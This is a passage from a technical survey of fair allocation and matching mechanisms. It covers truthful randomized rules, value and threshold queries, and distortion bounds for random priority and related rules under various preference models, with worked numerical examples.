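2. It runs partial allocation for these 50 on all 100 items, counting each agent's value as its gain over a blind draw.
3. It gives each of the 50 agents half of the chances that partial allocation produces, and fills the rest of the agent's row with a blind draw until the row adds up to 1.
4. It repeats the procedure for the other 50 agents with whatever remains of the items, and continues until fewer than four agents are left. These share the remainder uniformly.

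There are always enough items for the third step. Partial allocation uses at most one unit of each item, so halving its result leaves at least half of each item. An agent keeps between 37 and 100 per cent of its chances, so after halving it holds between 0.18 and 0.5 of an item. The blind draw therefore needs to supply at most 0.82 of an item per agent, or 41 items in all. This takes 0.41 of each item, and at least 0.5 is available. With three agents left, rounding would give a sample of two, who could need 1.63 items when only 1.5 are sure to be available, so the procedure stops at that point.

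The rule is truthful because an agent's report cannot affect when the agent is drawn or what remains at that time. Once drawn, the agent gets the value of a blind draw plus half its gain under partial allocation, and an honest report maximises that gain. Agents who remain at the end get a lottery that doesn't depend on their reports.

### The guarantee for each agent

Abebe and colleagues compare their rule with each agent's value in the Nash bargaining solution, the same benchmark used for probabilistic serial. A rule's loss is the largest factor by which any agent falls short of this benchmark under any valuations. The agents' values need no normalisation because the benchmark does not depend on anyone's scale.

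If every agent values item 1 most and the other items equally, the benchmark is a blind draw. This holds even if one agent values item 1 at 2, another values it at 1,000, and both value every other item at 1, because the two agents make the same choices between lotteries.

Randomized partial improvement loses at most a factor of 4e·ρ, or about 10.9ρ. One factor of 2 comes from the chance that the rule doesn't draw the agent in the first round, and the other from handing out only half of what partial allocation produces. The factor e comes from the penalties.

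The number ρ accounts for the difference between the benchmark for the sampled agents and the benchmark for all the agents. Abebe and colleagues give an example in which an agent does worse with fewer competitors. Agent a values three items at 1, 2 and 0, agent b values them at 0, 2 and 1, and agent c values them at 0, 0 and 1. Nash welfare, the product of the agents' values, is highest when a gets item 1, b gets item 2 and c gets item 3. If c leaves, item 3 becomes available to b, and Nash welfare is then highest when a and b toss a coin for item 2. Agent b's expected value falls from 2 to 1.5, a factor of 4/3.

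The largest possible ρ is at most of order 2^(2√log n) and at least of order 2^(√log n/2), with logarithms to base 2. Both bounds grow more slowly than any positive power of n. The proof of the upper bound starts with an agent that loses a factor d when others leave. About d/3 agents who received some of its items must then have lost at least a factor of d/4. Repeating the argument for these agents shows that if ρ were too large, the number of agents who lost would exceed the total number of agents.

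A small change to the fifth section's instance against random priority defeats every ordinal rule. Suppose 99 agents rank item 1 first, and each has a different second choice among the other 99 items. The 100th agent is happy with any item except item 1. An ordinal rule uses only rankings, and it must give at least one of the 99 agents item 1 with a chance of at most 1/99. That agent may value its second choice at almost nothing, while the other 98 like their second choices almost as much as item 1. The benchmark gives that agent item 1, the other 98 their second choices, and the 100th agent the remaining item. Under the ordinal rule, the agent who needs item 1 gets at most about 1/99 of its benchmark value.

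Randomized partial improvement draws this agent in the first round with probability 1/2. If drawn, the agent gets item 1 with probability slightly above 1/2, since this does the others almost no harm. The agent's overall chance of getting item 1 is therefore at least 25 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent under the ordinal rule.

In general, ordinal rules can lose a factor of at least n − 1. The comparison with the new rule depends on the size of the group:

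| Agents | Ordinal rules can lose at least | Randomized partial improvement loses at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,999 | about 6,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | about 21,000 |

These figures use the explicit bound on ρ in the proof, 4·2^(2√log n). With fewer than about 6,000 agents, the resulting bound for the new rule is larger than n − 1, so the theorem does not establish an advantage. But the bound on ρ is probably far too high. Abebe and colleagues tested a large set of instances and never found a ρ above 1. If ρ is 1, the rule loses at most a factor of 10.9 and beats the ordinal limit with 12 or more agents.

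### How this fits with the limit on total welfare

No truthful rule can guarantee more than a share of order 1/√n of the highest possible total welfare. This is consistent with the result of Abebe and colleagues, because a lottery can meet every agent's benchmark and still have low total welfare.

For example, in the unit-sum instance with ten specialists and 90 other agents who value each contested item at 0.1, a blind draw gives each specialist a 1 per cent chance of its item and everyone else a 10 per cent chance of one of the ten items. The Nash bargaining solution splits the remaining chances equally, which raises every agent's chance by 0.9 percentage points. Each specialist then has only a 1.9 per cent chance, and the total value is 1.17, compared with 10 for the best matching. Even a rule that matched this benchmark exactly would achieve less than 12 per cent of the best total.

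In the example with 99 similar agents, the two measures disagree in the opposite direction. Under an ordinal rule, one agent loses nearly everything. This lowers a total that could be close to 100 by less than one unit, but the per-agent measure counts the loss in full. Using reported values improves the per-agent measure most when a few agents have much more at stake than the others and the others lose little by giving way.

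Protecting individuals can also greatly reduce total welfare. If 100 agents each want only their own favourite and all the favourites differ, random priority achieves the maximum total welfare of 100. Randomized partial improvement achieves only about 40. It gives each agent drawn in the first round a 50.5 per cent chance of its favourite, and later agents do worse because earlier blind draws have used up part of their favourites. An organiser who mainly cares about total welfare has little reason to use this rule.

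Abebe and colleagues ask whether some truthful rule can come within a constant factor of every agent's benchmark. Their rule might already do so on valuations that arise in practice, since the instances with a large ρ are highly contrived. In general, a rule that computes the benchmark for only some of the agents must deal with the possibility that an agent does worse when its competitors leave.

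## Asking each agent for a few values

Most people can rank 100 items fairly easily, but coming up with 100 values is a lot to ask. An organiser can instead collect the rankings and ask each agent for its value for only one, two or three items. Researchers call such a question a *value query*.

If agents answer honestly, asking each of them two questions about their values lets a deterministic rule guarantee a share of order 1/√n of the best total, for any non-negative values. Random priority guarantees a share of the same order, but it uses a lottery and assumes that values are on a common scale. Papers on this subject state their results as distortion, the inverse of the guaranteed share.

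### Why one question is not enough

Without a common scale for values, the organiser must ask agents about their favourite items. Suppose all n agents rank the items in the same order. If the organiser gives item 1 to one agent without asking another about it, the unasked agent may value it at a million times the total the rule achieves. With only one question per agent, the organiser therefore has to ask every agent about item 1, except perhaps the one who receives it.

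Now suppose every agent answers that item 1 is worth 1. The organiser then has only the information that a deterministic ordinal rule uses under unit-range. The fourth section showed that such a rule can't guarantee more than 1/(n − 1) of the best total, so the distortion is at least n − 1.

Asking each agent how much it values its favourite item is enough to prevent an unlimited loss. If the organiser picks the matching with the highest total of reported values, the total value achieved is at least the largest value reported. The best possible total is at most n times that value, so the distortion is at most n.

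### The two-question rule

The rule in *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2022) uses a modified serial dictatorship to pick the item for the second question. For simplicity, let n be a square number.

1. The organiser asks each agent for its value for its favourite item.
2. It makes √n copies of every item, and the agents pick one copy each in any fixed order. Call the item an agent picks its *test item*. This step needs only the rankings.
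3. It asks each agent for its value for its test item.
4. It sets every value it has not learned to 0 and chooses the matching with the highest total.

At most √n agents share any test item, because each item has only √n copies. In any matching, at most √n agents receive something they prefer to their test item. If an agent prefers some item to its test item, all √n copies of that item must have been gone when the agent chose. The n agents take only n copies, so they can exhaust at most √n items, and a matching gives each of those to only one agent.

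To prove the guarantee, take a matching with the highest possible total, and again call the item it gives an agent that agent's target. Let R be the total of the learned values in the rule's matching. The best total splits into three parts:

- Some agents have already given their value for their target. These values add up to at most R, because the rule chose the best matching on the values it learned.
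- Other agents like their test item at least as much as their target. Replacing each target's value with the test item's value can only raise this part. At most √n of these agents share a test item, so the part is at most √n times what the organiser would get by giving each test item to the agent in its group who values it most. That is a matching on learned values, so it yields at most R, and the part is at most √n·R.
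- The remaining agents prefer their target to their test item. There are at most √n of them. Each values its target no more than its favourite, and no favourite is worth more than R, because the rule could have given that agent its favourite. This part is also at most √n·R.

The best total is therefore at most (1 + 2√n)·R, and the rule's true total is at least R.

### An example with nine agents

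Suppose nine agents, A to I, all rank nine items in the same order, from 1 to 9, and items 5 to 9 are worth nothing to anyone. If there are three copies of each item and the agents choose in alphabetical order, A, B and C pick item 1, the next three pick item 2, and the last three pick item 3.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Test item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
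| Agent B | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent C | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent D | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Agent E | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent F | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent G | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Agent H | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Agent I | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The organiser learns the whole first column and each agent's value for its test item. On these numbers it gives item 1 to A, item 2 to D and item 3 to H, for a total of 18. The best matching gives items 1, 2, 3 and 4 to A, G, B and D respectively, for a total of 28.

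This example includes all three parts of the proof. A has given its value for its target and adds 10. B and D prefer their test items to their targets and add 6 and 4. G prefers its target, item 2, to its test item and adds 8. The organiser missed B's and G's strong second choices because it asked B about its favourite twice and asked G about item 3.

The rule still achieves 64 per cent of the best total, far more than the one seventh it guarantees for nine agents. Random priority would give every agent a one-in-nine chance of each item, for an expected total of 11.8, or 42 per cent of the best total.

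### What the second question buys

The guarantee has the same order as random priority's, but random priority needs a lottery and normalised values. If values have no common scale, no truthful rule can guarantee more than a share of order 1/n. With 10,000 agents, that is about 0.01 per cent, while the two-question rule guarantees 0.5 per cent. On unit-range values random priority guarantees more, about 1.4 per cent, so the second question's only advantage there is that it removes the lottery.

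The theorem holds for any scale, but the organiser still has to choose one. Agents can't give a definite answer to "what is your favourite item worth to you?" until the organiser supplies a unit that means the same to everyone, such as hours of travel saved.

The answers don't have to be exact. Suppose every answer is within a factor c of the truth. Counting only the values the organiser asked about, the matching that looks best is then worth at least 1/c² as much as any other, so the distortion grows by a factor of at most c². If answers are up to 50 per cent too high or a third too low, the distortion grows by a factor of at most 2.25, however large the group. The organiser can put both questions on one form, because the second does not depend on the answer to the first.

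### The trade-off between questions and loss

In *A Few Queries Go a Long Way*, Amanatidis and colleagues prove that every deterministic rule that asks each agent k questions has a distortion of at least order n^(1/k)/k. For constant k this is order n^(1/k), so the two-question rule's distortion has the best possible order.

In the proof, all agents rank the items in the same order, and there is one more block of items than the organiser has questions. Suppose there are two questions and 10,000 agents. The first block is item 1, the second is the next 100 items, and the third is the 4,800 after that. The remaining items are worthless. An agent asked about an item in the first, second or third block answers 1, 1/100 or 1/10,000 respectively. If every agent values the item it receives at this standard amount, the rule's total is 2.48, with 1 from each of the first two blocks and 0.48 from the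 third.

Each agent leaves at least one block uncovered, and it may value the items there as much as those in the block above.

- If the organiser has not asked some agent about item 1 and gives the item to another, the first agent may value it at 100 or more.
- If at least 100 agents get neither a question about the second block nor an item from it, they may value its items at 1 each. Giving them those items would yield 100.
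- Otherwise, at least 9,799 agents have used both questions on the first two blocks. At most 4,800 of them receive an item from the third block, and the others may value its items at 1/100. Giving 4,800 of them those items would yield 48.

The rule therefore achieves at most about 5 per cent of the best total in the worst case, whichever items the organiser asks about.

With more questions, the organiser can search along each agent's ranking. Values fall from the top of the ranking to the bottom, so the organiser needs about log₂ n questions to find where they drop below a given fraction of the favourite's value. The rule of Amanatidis and colleagues finds b such points for each agent, which divide the items into bands. It values each item at the lower limit of its band and chooses the matching with the highest total value.

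If the values in each band differ by a factor of at most n^(1/(b+1)), the distortion is at most 2n^(1/(b+1)). Rounding values down within the bands contributes n^(1/(b+1)) to this bound, and items below the last band contribute the rest. Each of those items is worth less than a fraction n^(−b/(b+1)) of the agent's favourite, so n agents with such items lose at most n^(1/(b+1)) times the largest favourite value. Asking each agent order log n questions therefore gives a distortion of order n^(1/k) for any constant k, and asking order log² n questions gives a constant distortion.

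When b is small, the search takes many questions for little improvement. For 10,000 agents, one boundary takes about 15 questions and guarantees a distortion of 200, which is hardly better than the two-question rule's 201.

### Repeating the test-item step

Ebadian and Shah's *Every Bit Helps* gives a rule that needs no search and works for any constant number of questions. With k questions per agent, its distortion is at most k·n^(1/k). The rule repeats the test-item step with fewer copies each time, and agents who gave higher answers in the previous round pick first.

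With 1,000 agents and three questions, the organiser makes 1,000 copies of each item in the first round, 100 in the second and 10 in the third. In the first round, each agent gets its favourite as a test item. In the second, agents pick in order of their values for their favourites, and in the third, in order of their values for their second test items. For each agent, the organiser then credits each item with the highest value the agent has given for that item or for any item it ranks lower, and chooses the best matching based on these credited values.

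Let R be the total credited to that matching, and let T₁, T₂ and T₃ be the agents' total values for their test items in the three rounds. Test items with 100 copies each can be split into 100 matchings, and the best of these is worth at least T₂/100, so R ≥ T₂/100. In the same way, R ≥ T₁/1,000 and R ≥ T₃/10. The agents again fall into three groups:

- Some prefer their target to their second test item. Each of them found all 100 copies of its target taken by agents whose favourites were worth at least as much. No two of these agents have the same target, so the sets of 100 do not overlap, and the favourites of the whole group are worth at most T₁/100. Their targets are worth no more than that, which is at most 10R.
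- Some like their second test item at least as much as their target but prefer the target to their third test item. By the same argument, their targets are worth at most T₂/10, which is also at most 10R.
- The rest like their third test item at least as much as their target, so their targets are worth at most T₃, which is again at most 10R.

The best total is therefore at most 30R, and 30 is 3 × 1,000^(1/3). For 10,000 agents, the guarantees of the two approaches are:

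| Questions per agent | Method | Distortion at most | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Favourites only | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 2 | Test items | 200 | 0.5% |
| 3 | Test items | 65 | 1.5% |
| 4 | Test items | 40 | 2.5% |
| 9 | Test items | 25 | 4.0% |
| about 44 | Search | 20 | 5.0% |
| about 187 | Search | 3.9 | 26% |

Three questions are therefore enough to beat random priority's guarantee for unit-range values in a group of this size. The bound k·n^(1/k) is lowest when k is near the natural logarithm of n, so the test-item method's guarantee stops improving after about nine questions here. The method also needs several rounds, because each round's picking order depends on earlier answers. Ebadian and Shah report that constant distortion requires at least order log n questions, and they leave open where the required number lies between that and log² n.

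Questions are more useful when values are normalised. Under unit-range, the organiser already knows that each agent's favourite item is worth 1, so k questions are as useful as k + 1 without normalisation. A single question about the test item then guarantees a distortion of 2√n. Under unit-sum, the lower bound of Amanatidis and colleagues falls to order n^(1/(k+1)) for constant k. With two questions, this leaves a gap between n^(1/3) and √n.

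The effect of a question depends on the matching problem. In *stable matching*, both sides have preferences, and no two agents may prefer each other to their partners. *The Distortion of Stable Matching* (Filos-Ratsikas and Kalantzis, 2026) shows that one question per agent reduces the distortion in this problem from unlimited to 2. Getting below 2 takes at least order log n questions, or order n if the organiser must fix them all in advance.

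### Asking which items pass a threshold

Naming an item's value is harder than saying whether it is worth more than a given amount. Conference organisers already use this kind of question when they ask reviewers which papers they are eager, willing or unwilling to review.

The third section gave the best distortion of random rules with t thresholds under unit-sum, which is of order n^(1/(t+1)). For deterministic rules, Latifian and Voudouris prove that it is of order n^(1/t). The difference comes from how low the lowest threshold must be. If every threshold is at least 1/(n − 1), the agents may report that no item passes any of them. A deterministic rule must then choose a matching blindly, and every agent may value its item at 0. To avoid this, the organiser must set the lowest threshold near 1/n, which leaves only t bands to cover the range up to 1. A blind random draw has an expected total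 value of 1 under unit-sum, so a random rule can use one half the time and set its lowest threshold higher.

The deterministic rule spaces its thresholds by equal factors down to 1/(2n), treats each item as worth the bottom of its band, and picks the matching with the highest total value. Its distortion is at most 2·(2n)^(1/t). For 10,000 agents, this bound is 40,000 with one threshold, 283 with two and 3.9 with fifteen. Fifteen thresholds do about as well as 187 value queries, but each agent must place all 10,000 items in bands. When agents have capacities and items have several copies, as in assigning papers to reviewers, the distortion bounds have the same order as long as the capacities and numbers of copies stay constant.

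Ma, Menon and Larson (2020), in *Improving Welfare in One-sided Matching using Simple Threshold Queries*, ask each agent to rank the items and answer one yes-or-no question about each. They trust rankings more than numbers, so they require a matching that is efficient by the rankings and use the answers to choose among such matchings. Under unit-range, their deterministic rules have a distortion of order √n, which is the best possible with this information. Under unit-sum, the rules achieve order n^(2/3), and the lower bound is again order √n.

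For unit-range valuations, a simple argument gives the √n bound. Each agent ticks the items it values at 1/√n or more, and we find a matching that gives as many agents as possible a ticked item. Agents then swap items as long as a swap benefits everyone involved. No agent loses a ticked item, because any item it likes better is also ticked. In the resulting efficient matching, at least one agent has its favourite item, worth 1.

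Suppose the best matching gives k agents an item they ticked. The other agents get less than 1/√n each, so the matching's total value is at most k + √n. The rule's total value is at least 1 and at least k/√n. The distortion is therefore at most 2√n, by the first of these lower bounds if k is below √n and by the second otherwise.

### Honest answers

All these guarantees assume that agents answer honestly, but agents can gain by lying. In the nine-agent example, G ends up with a worthless item. If G claims that item 1 is worth 11 instead of 9, the organiser takes the item from A and gives it to G. A could then claim 12, and nothing stops the numbers from rising until they are meaningless. A common scale prevents this lie, but an agent can still exaggerate the value of its test item.

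Asking fewer questions does not get around the limit on truthful rules. Suppose honest answers were always best for every agent under some question-and-answer rule. The organiser could then collect full valuations, work out each agent's answers from them, and run the same rule. This version would also be truthful, because a false valuation would only produce answers the agent could have given anyway. No truthful rule can guarantee more than a share of order 1/√n of the maximum welfare on normalised values, so the question-and-answer rule can't either. The three-question rule and the rule with two random thresholds both have a distortion of order n^(1/3), which is better than this limit allows, so they rely on agents being honest even when lying would benefit them. The two-question rule also relies on this honesty when values have no common scale, because the limit there is order 1/n.

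Strategic agents can make the outcome much worse than the guarantee. Christodoulou and colleagues showed, as the sixth section describes, that the worst equilibrium of a deterministic rule can lose a factor of order n² under unit-sum. Rules that ask for a few values are therefore most useful where the organiser can check the answers or measure the values itself. An employer assigning tasks, for instance, could time each worker on two trial tasks, one for each question, instead of relying on the worker's word.

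## Preferences of a restricted form

Random priority's guarantee of order 1/√n covers every unit-range or unit-sum valuation, including some very contrived ones. If preferences are known to take a particular form, the guarantee is sometimes much stronger. When agents accept some items and reject the rest, or when their values fall in equal steps down their rankings, random priority achieves at least a constant share of the maximum total welfare, however many agents there are. When preferences are based on distances, it can still do very badly.

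### Yes-or-no values

Suppose every agent values each item at 1 or 0, as when workers mark the shifts they are willing to take. The highest possible total value is then the largest number of agents who can each get an item they want in a single allocation.

Agents now have many ties to break, and how they break them affects the total. In the third section's instance with 100 agents, agent i wants the first i items for i up to 14, and the other 86 agents want only item 1. If agents break ties in favour of the lowest-numbered item, any of the 86 who miss item 1 take items 2, 3 and so on, which they do not want but others do. The total is 1.91 out of 14, no better than before.

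Adamczyk and colleagues prove that random priority achieves at least a third of the best total when agents choose uniformly at random among equally good items. Their proof again tracks the intact pairs of agents and targets from the second section, but counts only agents who want their targets. It compares the number of pairs each pick breaks with the value the pick adds. In a round with m agents waiting, let y be the number who want their target and can still get it, and let z be the number who want none of the remaining items. No agent is in both groups, so y + z ≤ m.

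- With probability 1 − z/m, the agent who chooses wants something. Its pick adds 1 to the total and breaks at most two pairs.
- With probability z/m, it wants nothing. Its pick adds nothing, and since it chooses at random among m items, it takes somebody's target with probability y/m, which is at most 1 − z/m.

The expected number of broken pairs is therefore at most 3(1 − z/m), three times the expected gain. By the end of the run every pair is broken, so the total gain is at least a third of the original number of pairs.

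Random priority's worst-case share of the maximum welfare lies between a third and about 44 per cent. The upper figure comes from an instance simulated by Adamczyk and colleagues, in which 10,000 agents each want an item of their own, half of them also want every item belonging to the other half, and ten million further agents want nothing. Random priority satisfied about 4,378 of the 10,000.

A short calculation reproduces this figure. Call the two halves the flexible agents and the owners, and let s be the share of all agents still waiting. The flexible agents nearly always pick an owner's item, because there are thousands of those and only one of their own. The huge crowd takes items at random. Picks by these two groups and the owners reduce the share of owners' items left to 2s² − s, which reaches zero when half of all agents have chosen. By then, half of the flexible agents and a quarter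 of the owners have received an item they want. Later, another eighth of the flexible agents find their own item still there. The total is 5,000 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 4,375.

Most of this loss comes from agents who take items they don't want. If they stood aside, the same calculation would give 68 per cent. Adamczyk and colleagues apply this idea in a rule that ranks the items at random, calls the agents in random order, and gives each agent the highest-ranked remaining item that it says it wants. Agents who say they want none of the remaining items receive leftovers at the end.

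This procedure is familiar from *online matching*, where one side is known in advance and members of the other arrive one at a time and must be matched immediately or not at all. Karp, Vazirani and Vazirani proved in 1990 that ranking the known side at random gives a matching at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, as large as the largest possible, even if an adversary chooses the order of arrival. Mahdian and Yan raised this guarantee to 69 per cent when the order is random, as it is here.

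The 69 per cent guarantee depends on agents saying so when they want none of the remaining items. They gain nothing by saying so and lose nothing by taking an item anyway. If they take one at random, only the guarantee of one third remains.

With yes-or-no values, all of the welfare loss can be avoided, because every efficient matching has the highest total value. If a matching could be larger, some chain of reassignments would satisfy one more agent while keeping every satisfied agent satisfied. The truthful extension of random priority by Krysta and colleagues always ends in an efficient matching, even with ties, so it reaches the optimum. Adamczyk and colleagues had conjectured that no truthful rule that treats agents alike could reach the optimum in reasonable time, because their own candidate draws from the set of all best matchings, which is hard to compute. The extension can, when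 run with a random order, because it only has to search for chains of reassignments, which is quick.

### Values that fall evenly

Suppose instead that every agent values its first choice at 1 and each later choice at 1/n less than the one before, down to 1/n for the last. If all agents rank the items in the same order, every matching now has the same total value, so ordinal rules lose no welfare on what was their worst instance.

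The agent who picks in position t gets its t-th choice or better, which is worth at least (n − t + 1)/n. These minimum values add up to (n + 1)/2, and no matching has a total value above n. Bhalgat and colleagues conclude that any picking order achieves at least half of the maximum total value.

A fixed picking order can't guarantee more than half of the maximum total welfare. Suppose agent 1 ranks item 1 first and item 100 second, while every later agent i ranks items i − 1, i − 2 and so on down to 1, and then item i. If the agents pick in order from 1 to 100, each agent i gets its i-th choice, for a total of 50.5. Giving item 100 to agent 1 and item i − 1 to every other agent i yields a total of 99.99.

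A random order does better because an agent's target is unlikely to disappear early. Averaged over the agents, the chance that an agent who picks after t others finds its target gone is at most (t + 1)/n. To prove this, Bhalgat and colleagues fix the order of everyone except one agent, A. If one of the first t others takes A's target, the target will also be gone after t + 1 picks when A is inserted anywhere in the order, because adding an agent never makes a taken item available again. So the chance that the target is gone when A picks after t others is at most the chance that it is gone after t + 1 picks in a random order. Exactly t + 1 items are gone after t + 1 picks, so these chances add up to at most t + 1 over the n agents.

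If some matching gives nearly everyone a choice close to the top, an agent who picks after a share x of the group gets a value of about 1 with probability at least 1 − x, and at least 1 − x otherwise. Its expected value is therefore at least 1 − x², which averages 2/3 over all positions. Bhalgat and colleagues construct an instance with exactly this loss. Agents and items form numbered blocks, and each agent likes a few random items from every earlier block slightly better than its target, the item it gets in the good matching. The items disappear block by block, and agents who lose their targets must take items from far down their rankings.

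When the best matching leaves some agents with poor items, Bhalgat and colleagues prove only 52.6 per cent for random priority, and they conjecture that this can be improved. No later paper seems to have closed the gap up to 2/3, but their own argument nearly does so when applied to each agent separately. Sort the agents by the value u of their targets, and let u(q) be the value that a share q of them fall below. An agent who picks after a share x of the group gets at least 1 − x, and gets u if its target is still there and worth more than that. In the worst case, the missing targets are the most valuable ones. Averaging over x then gives, for large n,

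expected total ≥ n × (1/2 + half the average of (u(q) − q)²),

where only positive differences count. The best total is n times the average of u(q). The ratio is lowest when u(q) is about q + 0.66, capped at 1, and it is then 0.66. Random priority's worst case therefore lies between 66 per cent and two thirds. Bhalgat and colleagues obtain the same 66 per cent for probabilistic serial, whose worst case is also at most two thirds.

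The floor disappears if agents may refuse items. Suppose an agent who accepts l items values them at 1 down to 1/l in equal steps. Among a million agents, suppose 10,000 are specialists who each accept only one item, with no two accepting the same one. The other 990,000 all rank the same 100 popular items first and accept one specialist's item as a last resort, with 99 of them for each specialist's item. The popular items are taken almost immediately. Each specialist then competes with 99 agents who value its item at only 1/101. Random priority yields a total value of about 250, while the best matching yields more than 10,000.

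Bhalgat and colleagues prove that random priority's guarantee in this setting is of order n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors. It is no lower because agents who barely value the specialists' items must have long lists, and agents with long lists get good value from the items at the top. Depriving them of that value would take more agents than there are. A fixed order guarantees only a share of order (log n)/n.

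### Counting satisfied agents

A third approach uses agents' rankings instead of values. The *ordinal welfare factor* of Bhalgat and colleagues is the expected share of agents who do at least as well as in a benchmark matching, in the worst case over all rankings and benchmarks.

No rule can have a factor noticeably above one half. Suppose all agents rank the items alike and the benchmark is a uniformly random matching. The agent who gets the j-th best item does at least as well as in the benchmark with probability (n − j + 1)/n. Summing over the items, the expected number of agents who do at least as well is (n + 1)/2, however the rule assigns the items. Some benchmark must be at least as unfavourable as the average one, so the factor is at most 1/2 + 1/(2n).

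Probabilistic serial reaches this limit. An agent eats items at least as good as its benchmark item until that item runs out, and the k-th item to run out lasts until at least time k/n. The agents' chances of getting an item at least as good as their benchmarks therefore add up to at least (1 + 2 + … + n)/n, which is (n + 1)/2. For random priority, the bound on missing targets gives a total of at least (n − 1)/2, which is one less.

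Agents who miss their benchmark item weaken the bound in this argument because they may take other items. If they took nothing, every item taken would satisfy somebody, and the same proof would give 1 − 1/e, the guarantee of Karp, Vazirani and Vazirani, instead of one half.

The factor of one half still holds when lists are incomplete, though it falls to order 1/K if each agent takes a bundle of K items. But it can be a poor guide to welfare. If the benchmark is the best matching in the instance with 14 flexible agents, half of all agents do at least as well under a uniform lottery, but most of these are agents whose benchmark item was worthless to them. The 13 flexible agents with benchmark items 2 to 14 do as well only 2 to 14 per cent of the time, and total welfare is 14 per cent of the best possible. Bhalgat and colleagues point out that the measure is not very informative when the benchmark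 satisfies few people.

### Costs that are distances

Families often want a nearby school, and patients a nearby doctor. The fourth section touched on this case, in which a rule's distortion is the total distance between agents and their items, divided by the minimum possible total distance.

Caragiannis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2016), in *Truthful Facility Assignment with Resource Augmentation*, proved that the expected total distance under random priority is at most n times the minimum, where n is the number of agents. The argument tracks C, the least total distance at which the agents still waiting could be matched. Suppose an agent takes its nearest item, at distance d, and the matching that achieves C had assigned that item to another agent. The other agent can take the first agent's assigned item instead, and by the triangle inequality this raises C by at most d.

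Since d is at most C, one pick can at most double C. With a fixed order, successive picks therefore cost at most 1, 2, 4 and so on times the original minimum, for a total of at most 2^n − 1 times that minimum. With a random order and m agents waiting, their distances to their nearest items add up to at most C, so C grows on average by a factor of at most 1 + 1/m. The pick made with m agents waiting costs on average at most (n + 1)/(m(m + 1)) times the original minimum. These terms add up to exactly n, and about half of that comes from the last pick.

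The fixed order can be that bad. Suppose agents are at positions 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a line, and items are at 2, 4, 8 and just to the left of 0. The best matching sends the first agent to the item near 0 and the others to the items at their own positions, for a total distance of just over 1. If the agents pick from left to right, the first finds the item at 2 slightly closer. The second then goes to 4, the third to 8, and the last must go back to the item near 0. The total is about 15, and with 20 agents it would exceed a million. Spare capacity greatly reduces this gap. Caragiannis and colleagues show that if the organiser doubles the number of copies of every item, the total distance under a fixed order is at most log₂(n + 1) times the original minimum, and with three times as many copies it is at most 3 times the minimum.

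On this line, the expected total distance under random priority is less than 3.2 for any number of agents, because a long chain occurs only if the agents choose in a very particular order. Placing larger groups at the far positions makes a long chain more likely. Suppose there is one agent at position 1 and each further position brings the total number of agents to four times what it was. The chain then passes each position with probability 3/4, while the distance doubles. With n agents, the expected total distance is at least n^0.29 times the minimum, or about 58 times for a million agents.

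This was the best lower bound for a decade. *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching* replaces the line with a branching network that gives the chain many routes, and proves that random priority can produce a total distance of order n/√(log n) times the minimum. The simple upper bound of n is therefore nearly tight.

Restricting preferences to distances helps random priority so little because distances don't limit the harm one pick can do. With yes-or-no values, a pick that adds 1 destroys at most 2. With evenly spaced values, a late agent is still guaranteed a minimum value. With distances, a displaced agent may have to go twice as far as the agent who displaced it, and the minimum total distance, against which the result is measured, can be tiny. When agents want to maximise the same kind of distances, *Tradeoffs Between Information and Ordinal Approximation for Bipartite Matching* (2017)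 shows that random priority secures at least 1/(1 + √2), about 41 per cent, of the best total, compared with a third for any fixed order, so the geometry itself is not the obstacle.

Probabilistic serial performs far worse than random priority, although the two rules converge when there are many copies of each item. Under probabilistic serial, all agents eat until the end, so a distant agent always gets a small chance of the farthest item. In the worst case, each layer added to the instance doubles the distance to that item but multiplies the chance of getting it by 5/9, so the expected distance grows by a factor of 10/9.

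| | Worst-case cost ÷ minimum cost |
|---|---|
| Fixed picking order | 2^n − 1 |
| Probabilistic serial | of order (10/9)^(n/2) |
| Random priority | between order n/√(log n) and n |
| Best known ordinal rule | of order n^0.79 |
| Limit for every ordinal rule | at least of order log n |

*Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching* gives the rule with the exponent 0.79. Because random priority's cost is concentrated at the end, the rule stops it while k agents are still waiting, when the expected cost is only about n/k times the minimum. It places the last k agents using clusters of nearby agents and items, formed in advance, with as many items as agents in each. A waiting agent takes an item in its own cluster, the agent who held that item takes one in their own cluster, and so on until somebody reaches a free item. No chain visits a cluster twice, which limits the chain's cost.

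The limit of order log n comes from *Distortion in metric matching with ordinal preferences* (Anari, Charikar and Ramakrishnan, 2023). The limit for truthful rules is higher, growing faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any power of n.

When agents and items lie on a line, the problem is nearly solved. *Optimal Metric Distortion for Matching on the Line* (Filos-Ratsikas, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2025) gives a deterministic ordinal rule whose total distance is at most 3 times the minimum. An organiser who knew all the positions could minimise total distance by matching agents to items from left to right. The order of some of the items can be inferred from the rankings, up to reversal. The rule matches agents to those items in the same order and assigns the rest arbitrarily. The theorem assumes that agents report their rankings honestly.

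No ordinal rule can guarantee a total distance below 3 times the minimum on a line. Suppose all agents rank the items alike. Some agent then has at most a 1/n chance of getting the last-ranked item. Suppose this agent is 1 away from that item on one side and just under 1 away from all the other agents and items, which share a single point on the other side. The best matching gives this agent the last-ranked item and has total distance 1. In any other matching, another agent travels almost 2 to that item and this agent travels almost 1, for a total of almost 3.

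Agents need not report full rankings when the organiser knows the distances between items. Gkatzelis, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Facility Assignment with Partial Information*, report an earlier result by Anshelevich and Zhu that rankings combined with these distances guarantee a total distance at most 3 times the minimum in any space, not only on a line. Gkatzelis and colleagues replace the rankings with a simpler question, asking each agent to mark every item that is at most 2.41 times as far away as its nearest one. Their rule estimates an agent's distance to an item as the distance from that item to the closest one the agent marked, then finds the matching with the smallest estimated total. The actual total distance is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41, times the minimum in any space. Neither the marks nor the distances between items guarantee any bound on their own.

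## Preferences drawn at random

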